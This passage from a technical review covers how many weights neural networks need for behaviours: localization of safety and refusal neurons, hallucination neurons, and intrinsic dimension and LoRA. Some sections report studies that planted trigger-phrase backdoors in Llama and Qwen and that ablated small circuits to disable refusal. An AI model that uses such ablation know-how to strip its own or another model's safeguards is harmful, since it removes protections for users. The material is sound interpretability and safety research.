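- SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of weight matrices, keeping those that rank high for every harmful query in a dataset.
- NLSR selects entries of a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank matrix that developers train alongside a frozen weight matrix.
- SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers.

For each of the first three methods, Li and colleagues prepared ten datasets covering many kinds of harm, one from the method's original paper and nine sampled from a public collection. They ran each method ten times on each model and measured agreement with the intersection over union (IoU), the number of units in all ten resulting sets divided by the number in at least one. They then removed the units the same method ranked as important for ordinary instructions and measured the IoU again.

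| Method | Models tested | IoU of ten sets | IoU without general-ability units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2 (7B, 13B), Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Llama-2 (7B, 13B), Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2 (7B), Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama-3, Qwen2.5 | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR | Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

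The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover several cutoffs, from the top 1% of weights to the top 9%.

These values are far above chance. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights have an expected IoU of about 0.005, and ten such sets have one of about $10^{-19}$, since a weight must be in all ten to count as shared. NLSR selects 20% of the entries, but ten random sets of that size would still give only about $10^{-7}$, so the 0.01 for Mistral is also well above chance.

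Chance is a weak baseline, though, because both SNIP and Wanda multiply by the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. Large weights will therefore recur whether or not they have anything to do with safety. This may be why Wanda, which uses no information about the final response, gives the highest overlap. Ten sets computed from ten harmless datasets would make a better baseline.

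Ten-way IoU is also a strict test, because a single dissenting dataset takes a weight out of the intersection, and a single stray selection adds one to the union. Suppose ten sets of equal size have 80% of their members in common, and the remaining fifth of each set is unique to it. The IoU is then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 10 \times 0.2} \approx 0.29,$$

which is about what SNIP scored on Llama-2-7B at the 1% cutoff. Any two of these sets would have an IoU of 0.67. The same 0.29 is also possible with only 31% in common, if the other members each appear in nine of the ten sets. Most of the first column is therefore compatible with a large common core. NLSR on Mistral is not, since an IoU of 0.01 means that the ten sets can have at most about 9% of their members in common.

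The drop in IoU in the second column is harder to dismiss, because the IoU can fall only when the discarded units are more common in the shared core than in the rest. So the weights identified with all ten datasets are disproportionately those that also matter for ordinary instructions, while the weights that look specific to safety vary with the data.

Li and colleagues also traced the source of the disagreement. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3, the overlap seemed to settle as they added datasets one at a time, and the last of the nine sampled datasets lowered it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The nine samples came from the same collection and were nearly identical in meaning, so the apparent convergence applied only to that collection.

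They then built datasets, each covering one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to give more similar sets of weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. With only five kinds of harm to compare, some of these correlations could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.28).

Li and colleagues could not compare SafeLayer in the same way, because half of its result did not replicate. They confirmed that a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge in the middle layers, with nearly the same pattern for all ten datasets. SafeLayer then pinpoints the safety layers by scaling the weights of different groups of consecutive layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used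 GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. They could not reproduce the published counts, and different question sets gave different layers. For Llama-2, the candidates for the last safety layer were 16, 20, 24 and 29.

Changing the type of input makes a bigger difference than changing the dataset. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched ten models that accept both text and images. It found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model for harmful text, mostly in the middle layers, but between zero and nine for harmful images, with no consistent location. Even the text neurons may carry less of the safety behavior than their name suggests, because removing them from some models mainly eliminated stock refusal phrases.

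### Hallucination neurons

Research on hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact, may help explain why such sets vary. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a sparse classifier to find a small group of neurons whose activity signals a hallucination, and reported that manipulating them changes how readily a model goes along with a prompt. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, then tested whether hallucination is really located in these neurons.

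They asked two four-billion-weight models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, questions from three datasets. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. They trained a classifier to tell these two groups apart from the activity of all 348,160 MLP neurons, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Between two and nine neurons kept a nonzero coefficient.

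A small number of neurons was enough to detect hallucinations, at least on some datasets. Cavus and colleagues measured detection as the probability that the classifier ranks a random hallucinated case above a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Gemma, this probability was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

The causal effect was much weaker. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues consider the effect small but real because the drop was statistically significant. However, silencing neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the classifier also selects neurons that signal correct answers.

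The neurons were not unique either. Of the 22 selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had activity that correlated strongly (above 0.7) with that of at least one unselected neuron. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training questions and repeated the selection, the average overlap between two runs ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. Replacing the penalty with one that spreads weight over correlated neurons changed most of the top-ranked neurons. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three sets.

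All of this follows from how the classifier works. If two neurons rise and fall together, it needs only one of them, and small differences in the data determine which one it selects. The classifiers still worked to some degree on datasets they had not seen, even where the selected neurons were completely different, so the signal is more stable than the list of neurons selected to carry it. The same could be true of safety weights, in which case a low IoU would not rule out a common mechanism.

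### Learning the mask directly

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a mask over the model's parts instead of ranking them one at a time, and leaves the weights unchanged. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained a mask over fixed weights, but the mask in *SafeSeek* has one switch for each attention head or neuron. Each switch is either on or off when the model runs, but training computes gradients as if it could vary continuously. The objective rewards splitting the model into a small circuit that produces the behavior and a remainder that lacks the behavior but otherwise works normally. Because the switches train together, this method can in principle find parts that matter only in combination.

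Yu and colleagues first tried it on backdoors, hidden behaviors they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning. One backdoor made the model refuse any request containing a certain phrase. In Llama, turning off 0.42% of the neurons reduced the trigger's success from 100% to 0% on data like that used for fine-tuning, and to 0.4% on other data. The score on school mathematics hardly changed, at 72.0% compared with 72.5%. A backdoor that made the model mislabel news articles was harder to remove, and still worked 30% of the time on new data. The small circuits are not very surprising, since they had planted the backdoors with a small, low-rank update.

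Refusal is a better test because it comes from the developers' own training. In Llama, turning off 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%. On a benchmark that wasn't used to find these heads and neurons, the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. They were therefore close to necessary for refusal. Turning them off also reduced general ability somewhat, as the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.

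It was probably not the smallest such set. When Yu and colleagues allowed switches only on neurons, turning off 0.32% of them had about the same effect without removing any heads. When they allowed switches only on heads, they removed 8.89% of the heads and disabled refusal less completely. The count depends on which units the search can turn off, and even a search that optimizes for small sets can return a larger set than necessary.

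Yu and colleagues also claim that the safety circuit is sufficient. When they kept only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons in Llama, no harmful request succeeded. But a request counted as successful only if another model judged the output harmful, so a model that produced gibberish would also have a success rate of zero. Yu and colleagues point out this problem in another experiment, where the success rate was low because the model had collapsed. The evidence that the circuit is necessary is much stronger than the evidence that it is sufficient.

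### A much smaller count for harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest share, but for a different behavior. The researchers looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer after an attack has bypassed its refusal. They used SNIP with a set difference but kept the sign of the score, which separates weights that make a response more likely from those that make it less likely. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights made harmful answers much rarer under several kinds of attack. In a model with eight billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

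Pruning random weights of similar size from the same matrices, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have the same effect. Most general abilities survived, although the models became more cautious and refused some harmless requests. Pruning weights found with one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced answers about others, such as hate speech, even though Orgad and colleagues had removed every example that fit both categories. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the set for trivia questions.

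These weights look much more like a fixed region than anything Li and colleagues found, but they don't store the model's knowledge of harmful subjects. The pruned models could still explain why a request was dangerous, and a little further training on harmful examples largely restored their answers. The weights are necessary but not sufficient, since deleting all the others destroys the model. The region also seems to be a product of alignment training. It was less distinct in base models, and in a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints it became separable from refusal only once training on preferred and rejected answers began.

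Orgad and colleagues applied the same approach to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, used the fine-tuned models to score the weights, and pruned the original models before fine-tuning them again. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice but became less broadly misaligned, whereas Nadaf's intervention on activation directions eliminated the narrow behavior too. Pruning weights found with one kind of advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another, but pruning random weights or the weights for harmful answers did not. This suggests that emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests depend on different weights.

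A comparison by Orgad and colleagues bears on whether refusal has a unique location. They disabled refusal in Llama-3.1-8B with two different scoring rules, one of which removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. The effects on behavior were similar, and they report an overlap of only 0.02% between the two sets of weights. If that is the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger one, the sets are almost disjoint, and removing weights in either of two unrelated places can disable refusal. If it is the intersection over union (IoU), about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger, because the IoU of sets this unequal in size could not exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one.

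### Whether a fixed safety region exists

According to Li and colleagues, there may be no fixed safety region, or current methods may be unable to find it. They also consider intermediate possibilities, such as a region without a sharp boundary, or one whose function other neurons take over when someone interferes with it.

Some evidence counts against a separate safety region. According to Li and colleagues' summary, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the directions in weight space that alignment training changes amplify safe and useful behavior equally. Chen and colleagues' shared neurons and the failure to find safety neurons for images are also evidence against one. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety weights does little to protect refusal during later training, which suggests that later training can bypass them.

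But known weaknesses in the methods would produce low overlap even if a common mechanism existed. The methods estimate each weight's importance from as few as 128 examples, cut the ranking at an arbitrary point, and choose more or less arbitrarily among parts with the same function. Overlap alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it compares lists of weights and not what the weights do.

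A more informative test would be to remove the weights found with one dataset and measure refusal on another. If sets with little overlap disable refusal equally well on all the data, they are interchangeable samples from one mechanism. If each set affects only requests like those that produced it, there is no common mechanism. The partial evidence so far favors interchangeable parts, at least for text. The neurons that Chen and colleagues identified worked on several benchmarks, Yu and colleagues' circuit was necessary on data it was not trained on, and the weights that Orgad and colleagues identified carried over from one kind of harm to another.

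If that is right, 3% is an upper limit on the size of the smallest set of weights whose removal disables refusal in Llama-2-chat. Far more weights could contribute to refusal. This would also help explain why researchers can control refusal with a single direction in the activations even though no single list of weights accounts for it, since many different weights can write to the same direction.

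## Training in random subspaces: intrinsic dimension

Pruning leaves open how much information went into choosing which weights to delete. Another way of counting degrees of freedom mostly avoids this problem. The researcher keeps every weight but restricts training to combinations of a few random directions in weight space. Because the directions are random, they contain no information about the task. If the network can't learn the task, the researcher adds more directions and tries again.

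*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced this measurement and called the result the intrinsic dimension. It is the number of degrees of freedom in an update, not the number of weights the update changes.

### How the measurement works

Training takes place in a random slice of weight space, as in the first section. With $D$ for the number of weights, Li and colleagues write the slice as

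$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights, the columns of $P$ are the random directions, and $z$ holds the $d$ trainable numbers, which start at zero. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches a chosen score.

They illustrate it with a toy problem that has 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave a flat set of solutions with 990 dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually meets a random plane, because 1 + 2 = 3, while two random lines usually miss. By the same rule, a random subspace needs 10 dimensions to meet a 990-dimensional set in a 1,000-dimensional space. When Li and colleagues ran the procedure, solutions first appeared at exactly $d = 10$, so the intrinsic dimension in this problem equals the number of conditions.

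Real networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so researchers have to choose what counts as a solution. Li and colleagues chose 90% of the score that ordinary training reaches. They also tried 100%, but the measured intrinsic dimension then varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as $D$, because tiny differences in accuracy changed it a lot.

### Classifiers and game players

These are their main results, which are now historical. The last three tasks use reinforcement learning.

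| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
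| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

For the first network, 750 is 0.4% of the weight count. Anyone with the two random seeds that generate $\theta_0$ and $P$ can rebuild the trained network from those 750 numbers. The accuracy targets were lenient, though, and the CIFAR-10 figures are for only about 50%.

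Li and colleagues trained networks on digits with randomly assigned labels. A network can learn such labels only by memorizing them, so they measured accuracy on the training images. One large fully connected network had an intrinsic dimension of about 750 with the true labels and 190,000 with the random ones, or 3.8 trained numbers per memorized label. The network had the same number of weights in both cases, so intrinsic dimension, unlike weight count, reflects how much regularity there is to learn.

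Intrinsic dimension also reflects how well the network's design suits the task. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way did not change the dimension for the fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike regardless of position. The dimension rose from 290 to 1,400 for the convolutional network, which processes neighboring pixels together.

Li and colleagues also compared 20 fully connected networks on MNIST. The networks' sizes differed by a factor of 24, but their intrinsic dimensions differed by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers concluded that once a network is large enough for the task, each extra weight just adds a dimension to the set of solutions.

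That does not hold everywhere. In *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, Shoaib and Li (2026) trained small networks to predict properties of materials from the arrangement of their atoms. When they widened a network, the threshold sometimes stayed at about the same share of the weights, so the number of dimensions needed grew. The shares were also much higher. Deciding whether a material is a metal took about 5% of the dimensions, but predicting its formation energy took half or more in two of the three designs.

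The criterion may explain part of the difference. On the tasks that predict a number, Shoaib and Li let the error rise by at most 10%. A classifier that can reach 98% accuracy meets the 90% criterion at about 88%, where it makes roughly six times as many errors. The amount of data can matter too. To predict a material's band gap, one design needed at most 5% of its dimensions with a tenth of the data, about 20% with a quarter, and 40% to 50% with all of it. Each figure is relative to the best error the network could reach with that much data, so more data also set a harder target.

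### Starting from a pretrained language model

All these experiments began training from random weights, but *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) began from pretrained ones. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of its full fine-tuning score on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT-Base, an earlier and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030. These figures come from a variant of the method in which some of the trained numbers scale the update separately for each layer. With purely random directions, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 and 774.

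To find out why the intrinsic dimensions were so small, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling on all six as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used data from those tasks. The researchers also compared many published models and found that larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. The models differed in pretraining method as well as size, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Still, this trend with size is the opposite of the one Shoaib and Li found in networks trained from scratch.

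Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of a description of the task, given what the pretrained model already contains. The 207 numbers take up less than a kilobyte, but they are useless without the model's 355 million parameters. The dimension measures how far the pretrained model was from doing the task, so a low value can mean that training elicited an ability the model already had. The 90% criterion also makes the result look better on a task with two possible answers, because guessing already gets half of them right.

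### Why success arrives suddenly

As the first section described, Larsen and colleagues found that the chance of success jumps from about 0 to about 1 as $d$ passes a threshold. They also explained why.

Let $S(\epsilon)$ be the low-loss region, the set of all weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$. Training in a random subspace can succeed only if the subspace, which passes through the starting point, meets this region. In the toy problem, we could tell when that happens by counting the dimensions of the solution set. But a low-loss region with some thickness has as many dimensions as the whole space, so what matters is how large it appears from the starting point. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking at the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon. The odds are better when the moon is closer.

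To make this precise, they project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point and measure the Gaussian width of its image,

$$w(T) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x,y\in T}\langle g,\,x-y\rangle,$$

where $T$ is the image and $g$ is a random vector with independent normal entries. This is roughly how far the image extends in a typical random direction. The square of the width behaves like a dimension. If the region were a flat $k$-dimensional subspace through the starting point, for example, the squared width would be close to $k$. Larsen and colleagues call the squared width the local angular dimension, $d_{\text{local}}$. From a result in probability called Gordon's escape theorem, they derive the threshold

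$$d^* = D - d_{\text{local}}.$$

A random subspace almost certainly misses the low-loss region if its dimension is well below the threshold. It almost certainly hits the region once its dimension is well above the threshold, at least if the region's image on the sphere has no dents or holes. For a real network, nobody can guarantee that the image has this shape, or that gradient descent will find a low-loss point whenever the subspace contains one.

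The formula accounts for both observed trends. A stricter target shrinks the region, which lowers $d_{\text{local}}$ and raises the threshold. A few steps of ordinary training move the starting point closer to the region, so the region covers a wider range of directions from that point and the threshold falls.

### A worked example

For a bowl-shaped loss, Larsen and colleagues derive a bound that is easy to calculate. Suppose the loss rises from its minimum as $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i w_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with radius $r_i = \sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$ in each direction. It is wide where the loss is flat and narrow where the loss is stiff, meaning steeply curved. If the starting point is at distance $R$ from the minimum, then approximately

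$$d_{\text{local}} \gtrsim \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{R^2+r_i^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^* \lesssim \sum_i \frac{R^2}{R^2+r_i^2}.$$

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and its loss is flat in 900 directions, with a radius of $10R$, and stiff in the other 100, with a radius of $0.1R$. Each flat direction adds $1/101$, or about 0.0099, to the bound on $d^*$, for a total of 8.9. Each stiff direction adds $1/1.01$, or about 0.99, for a total of 99.0. The threshold is therefore at most about 108 out of 1,000.

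The intrinsic dimension is therefore roughly the number of stiff directions, since the flat ones add almost nothing to it. Halving the starting distance lowers the bound to about 98. The bound does not show where in the network to look, because a stiff direction can be a combination of all 1,000 weights. The bound is also specific to random subspaces, and Larsen and colleagues needed far fewer directions when they took them from a finished training run.

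### The direction of travel

The bound uses only the distance to the minimum. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, show that the direction matters too. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance that the weights have to travel in direction $i$. For each candidate dimension $d$, Cheng and colleagues first find the number $\kappa$ that satisfies

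$$d = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

The best point in a random $d$-dimensional subspace then has, on average, an excess loss of about

$$\frac12\sum_i \frac{\kappa\,\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\,\Delta_i^2.$$

The predicted threshold is the smallest $d$ that brings this down to $\epsilon$. As $d$ grows, $\kappa$ shrinks and so does the excess loss.

In the example with 1,000 weights, the prediction depends heavily on how the distance $R$ is divided among the directions. If all of it lies along stiff directions, the formula gives about 108, almost the same as the bound. If it is spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, the formula gives about 91, and halving $R$ lowers that to about 60. If all of it lies along flat directions, the formula gives zero, because the starting point is already inside the low-loss region.

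In simulations with fixed curvatures and a fixed distance, Cheng and colleagues changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37 by changing the direction. Their formula predicted the threshold with a median error of 0.45%. They then used curvatures from trained networks. For a digit classifier with 6,634 weights, the measured threshold was 1,478 and the prediction was 1,480. Assuming an evenly spread distance would have given 998. For a larger digit classifier, the threshold was 151, and the same assumption would have given 7.

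These tests replaced the true loss with a bowl-shaped approximation and took the direction from a finished training run. They are good evidence for the geometry, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the thresholds before training. A small convolutional network was an exception to the rule that a closer start needs fewer dimensions. Starting from a briefly trained point halved the distance to the solution but raised the threshold from 431 to 744.

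Cheng and colleagues also used ordinary training on networks in random subspaces. The table gives the number of dimensions at which half the runs came within 0.05 of the loss of full training. Each range covers the results from different ways of generating the random directions.

| Network and task | Starting weights | Adjustable weights | Dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Random | 6,634 | 939–1,195 | 14–18% |
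| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Random | 19,466 | 3,072–6,144 | 16–32% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.8 million | about 380–600 | 0.02–0.03% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.8 million | about 3,100–3,300 | 0.17–0.18% |
| bert-tiny, movie reviews | Pretrained | 413,314 | 1,792–2,560 | 0.43–0.62% |

ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, and bert-tiny is a very small language model used to classify whether a review was positive. bert-tiny's count of adjustable weights excludes the input token vectors, which stayed fixed.

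The gap between the 14–32% of the two small networks and the 0.43–0.62% of bert-tiny is weak evidence for an effect of pretraining. Cheng and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled, and the ranges in the table overlap in absolute numbers. Bert-tiny's share is lower mostly because it has more weights, and ViT-Tiny has an even lower share without any pretraining.

The ViT-Tiny figures rest on an easy target, because the fully trained networks that set it reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million weights. They first measured about 6,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10. When they trained the full network better, the target became stricter, and no subspace size they had tried could reach it. In a separate comparison with matched training, a random subspace equaled the full network's test accuracy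 of about 90%, but it had about a million dimensions, or 9.4% of the number of weights.

The intrinsic dimension also depends on the optimizer. On the small convolutional network, gradient descent with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW, a more adaptive method. An intrinsic dimension means little unless it is reported with its target, starting point and optimizer.

### Counting stiff directions around a solution

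The sum that Cheng and colleagues use to find $\kappa$ is much older than their work. In the early 1990s, the physicist David MacKay used the same form to define a network's effective number of parameters,

$$\gamma = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the training loss in direction $i$ at the trained solution, and $\alpha$ is the strength of a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. A direction counts as nearly one parameter if the data constrain it much more strongly than the penalty does, and as nearly none if the penalty dominates. Setting $\alpha = 2\epsilon/R^2$ turns $\gamma$ into Larsen and colleagues' bound, so the network in the worked example has about 108 effective parameters.

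This formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum. Neural networks often violate that assumption, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The local learning coefficient, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, doesn't need it. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks. Apart from logarithmic factors,

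$$\text{volume}(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\Lambda},$$

and the exponent $\Lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is bowl-shaped in $k$ directions and exactly flat in the rest, the region's width in each of the $k$ directions is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\Lambda = k/2$. In a direction where the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance, the width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$. That direction adds 1/4 to the coefficient instead of 1/2, so in effect it counts as half a parameter.

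The definition takes the limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, where even slight curvature counts in full. In the worked example, all 1,000 directions have some curvature, so $\Lambda$ is 500. An estimate at a realistic tolerance could be close to 50, because the 900 nearly flat directions would contribute little. Neither the effective number of parameters nor the local learning coefficient depends on where training started, whereas the threshold in the worked example ranged from 108 to zero when only the direction of the starting point changed.

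### How reasoning chains change the count

The same model can need very different numbers of dimensions for the same problems, depending on how the training examples present the solutions. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 14 styles of answer. Some answers gave only the result, some reasoned in words, and some were short programs.

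Prasad and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of up to 30 sizes instead of using random projections, which are hard to optimize in large models. They recorded the smallest adapter that reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems. Their numbers are therefore counts of adapter weights and should not be compared with the 207 that Aghajanyan and colleagues reported. At best they are upper bounds on the intrinsic dimension, and possibly loose ones. Prasad and colleagues rely only on how the styles rank.

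For the model with four billion weights, programs needed the smallest adapter, with 1.49 million trained numbers. Ordinary reasoning in words, written by a larger model, needed 2.05 million. Bare answers needed 5,246 million, more than the number of weights in the model. This is possible because LoRA replaces the update to each matrix with a product of two matrices, which at full rank have more entries in total than the original.

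Styles with smaller adapters also tended to give better accuracy on new problems. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for one with a billion weights. Answer length predicted accuracy much less well, at 0.31 and 0.24. The predictability of the answer text to the model before fine-tuning came closer, at 0.82 and 0.63. This fits the idea that a good reasoning chain consists of steps the model can already take, so training has little to change.

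Inserting two irrelevant steps into short explanations raised the count from 3.92 million to 533 million. Replacing half of the explanations with ones that led to a wrong answer raised it to 2,730 million.

Memorization probably explains the largest numbers. The target was 63% accuracy on the training problems, but the model trained on bare answers solved only 15% of the test problems. It had apparently learned many training answers by rote, much as Li and colleagues' network learned random labels, and that takes a lot of capacity. A reasoning chain gives the model a procedure that works for many problems.

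On puzzles such as rotating a colored cube, answers without reasoning chains needed the smallest adapter (0.40 million parameters) and gave the best accuracy. This goes against the simpler theory that writing out steps always makes a task easier to learn. Prasad and colleagues compared only four styles on these puzzles, so the perfect rank correlation they report is weak evidence.

### Random guesses around pretrained weights

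If a pretrained model needs very few dimensions, perhaps it needs no directed training at all. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding small random noise to all the weights of a model and checking whether it got better at a task. They define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\bigr],$$

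the chance that random noise $\varepsilon$ improves the score $s$ by at least $m$. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, this chance rose steadily with size. Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of solutions, whereas around small ones a solution is a needle in a haystack.

Random changes to the weights that helped with one task, such as arithmetic, often hurt another, such as chemistry. Gan and Isola used this in a method called RandOpt, which tries several thousand random changes, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and combines the 50 resulting models' answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models with up to eight billion weights.

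RandOpt takes very little information from the training examples. Picking the best of 5,000 random changes takes about 12 bits, and picking the best 50 takes about 400. Nearly all of the ability must therefore have been in the model already. Consistent with this, the method achieved almost nothing without pretraining and did little for very small pretrained models.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, partly because a gain of a few points is a much easier target than 90% of the score from full training. Voting also accounts for much of the gain, since a single altered model was much less effective than 50. In the main comparison, the reinforcement learning methods gave only one answer per question, and they too improved when Gan and Isola let them vote.

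Third, many of the gains were superficial. Gan and Isola broke down the results of a three-billion-weight model on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a format that the automatic checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the original model had been wrong and RandOpt was right. A large part of the gains from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

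*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) questions how much the specialists depend on weight space. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and randomly shifts the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Selecting the best shifts and taking a vote among the resulting answers matches RandOpt's gains and sometimes exceeds them. A small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting those same scores, so the two methods may be nearly equivalent. Useful structure could still exist near the pretrained weights, but the success of random guessing is not good evidence for it.

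Researchers also disagree about step-by-step random search. In evolution strategies, a program tries a set of random changes to the weights, moves the weights toward the changes that scored well, and repeats. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this method becomes ineffective and unstable in large language models, because a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any useful one. It proposes searching a small space built from directions already known to reduce the loss.

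*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) tries to explain why populations of only 30 work on models with billions of weights. Its analysis splits the effect of each step into a useful signal and random noise, and the noise does damage only where the reward curves downward. In experiments on digit classification and on fine-tuning a language model for Sudoku, the gain per step rose with population size, then leveled off once averaging had reduced the noise enough to avoid that damage. So even if random directions are almost perpendicular to useful ones, as *Hyper-ES* claims, a step that is mostly noise can still improve the model, as long as most of the noise falls in flat directions.

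## Low-rank adapters and very small updates

Random subspaces are chosen without regard to the task, so they have to be fairly large before they happen to contain a good solution. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits only the number of directions in each weight matrix's update, and training determines which ones. Developers mostly use it to save memory, because they can freeze a large model and store a small adapter for each purpose. Researchers can also use it to measure how many directions the model needs to learn a behavior, by lowering the rank until it no longer learns it.

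### What an adapter trains

LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, and $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged.

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $\gamma\,(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the matrix's output, so $a$ determines which inputs it responds to. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter has 8,191 degrees of freedom, because doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves its output unchanged.

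Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices and three MLP matrices. Rank-1 adapters on all seven have 81,920 parameters per layer, or about 2.6 million for the whole model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) gives the total as 3 million. Either figure is less than 0.04% of the model's eight billion weights.

### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

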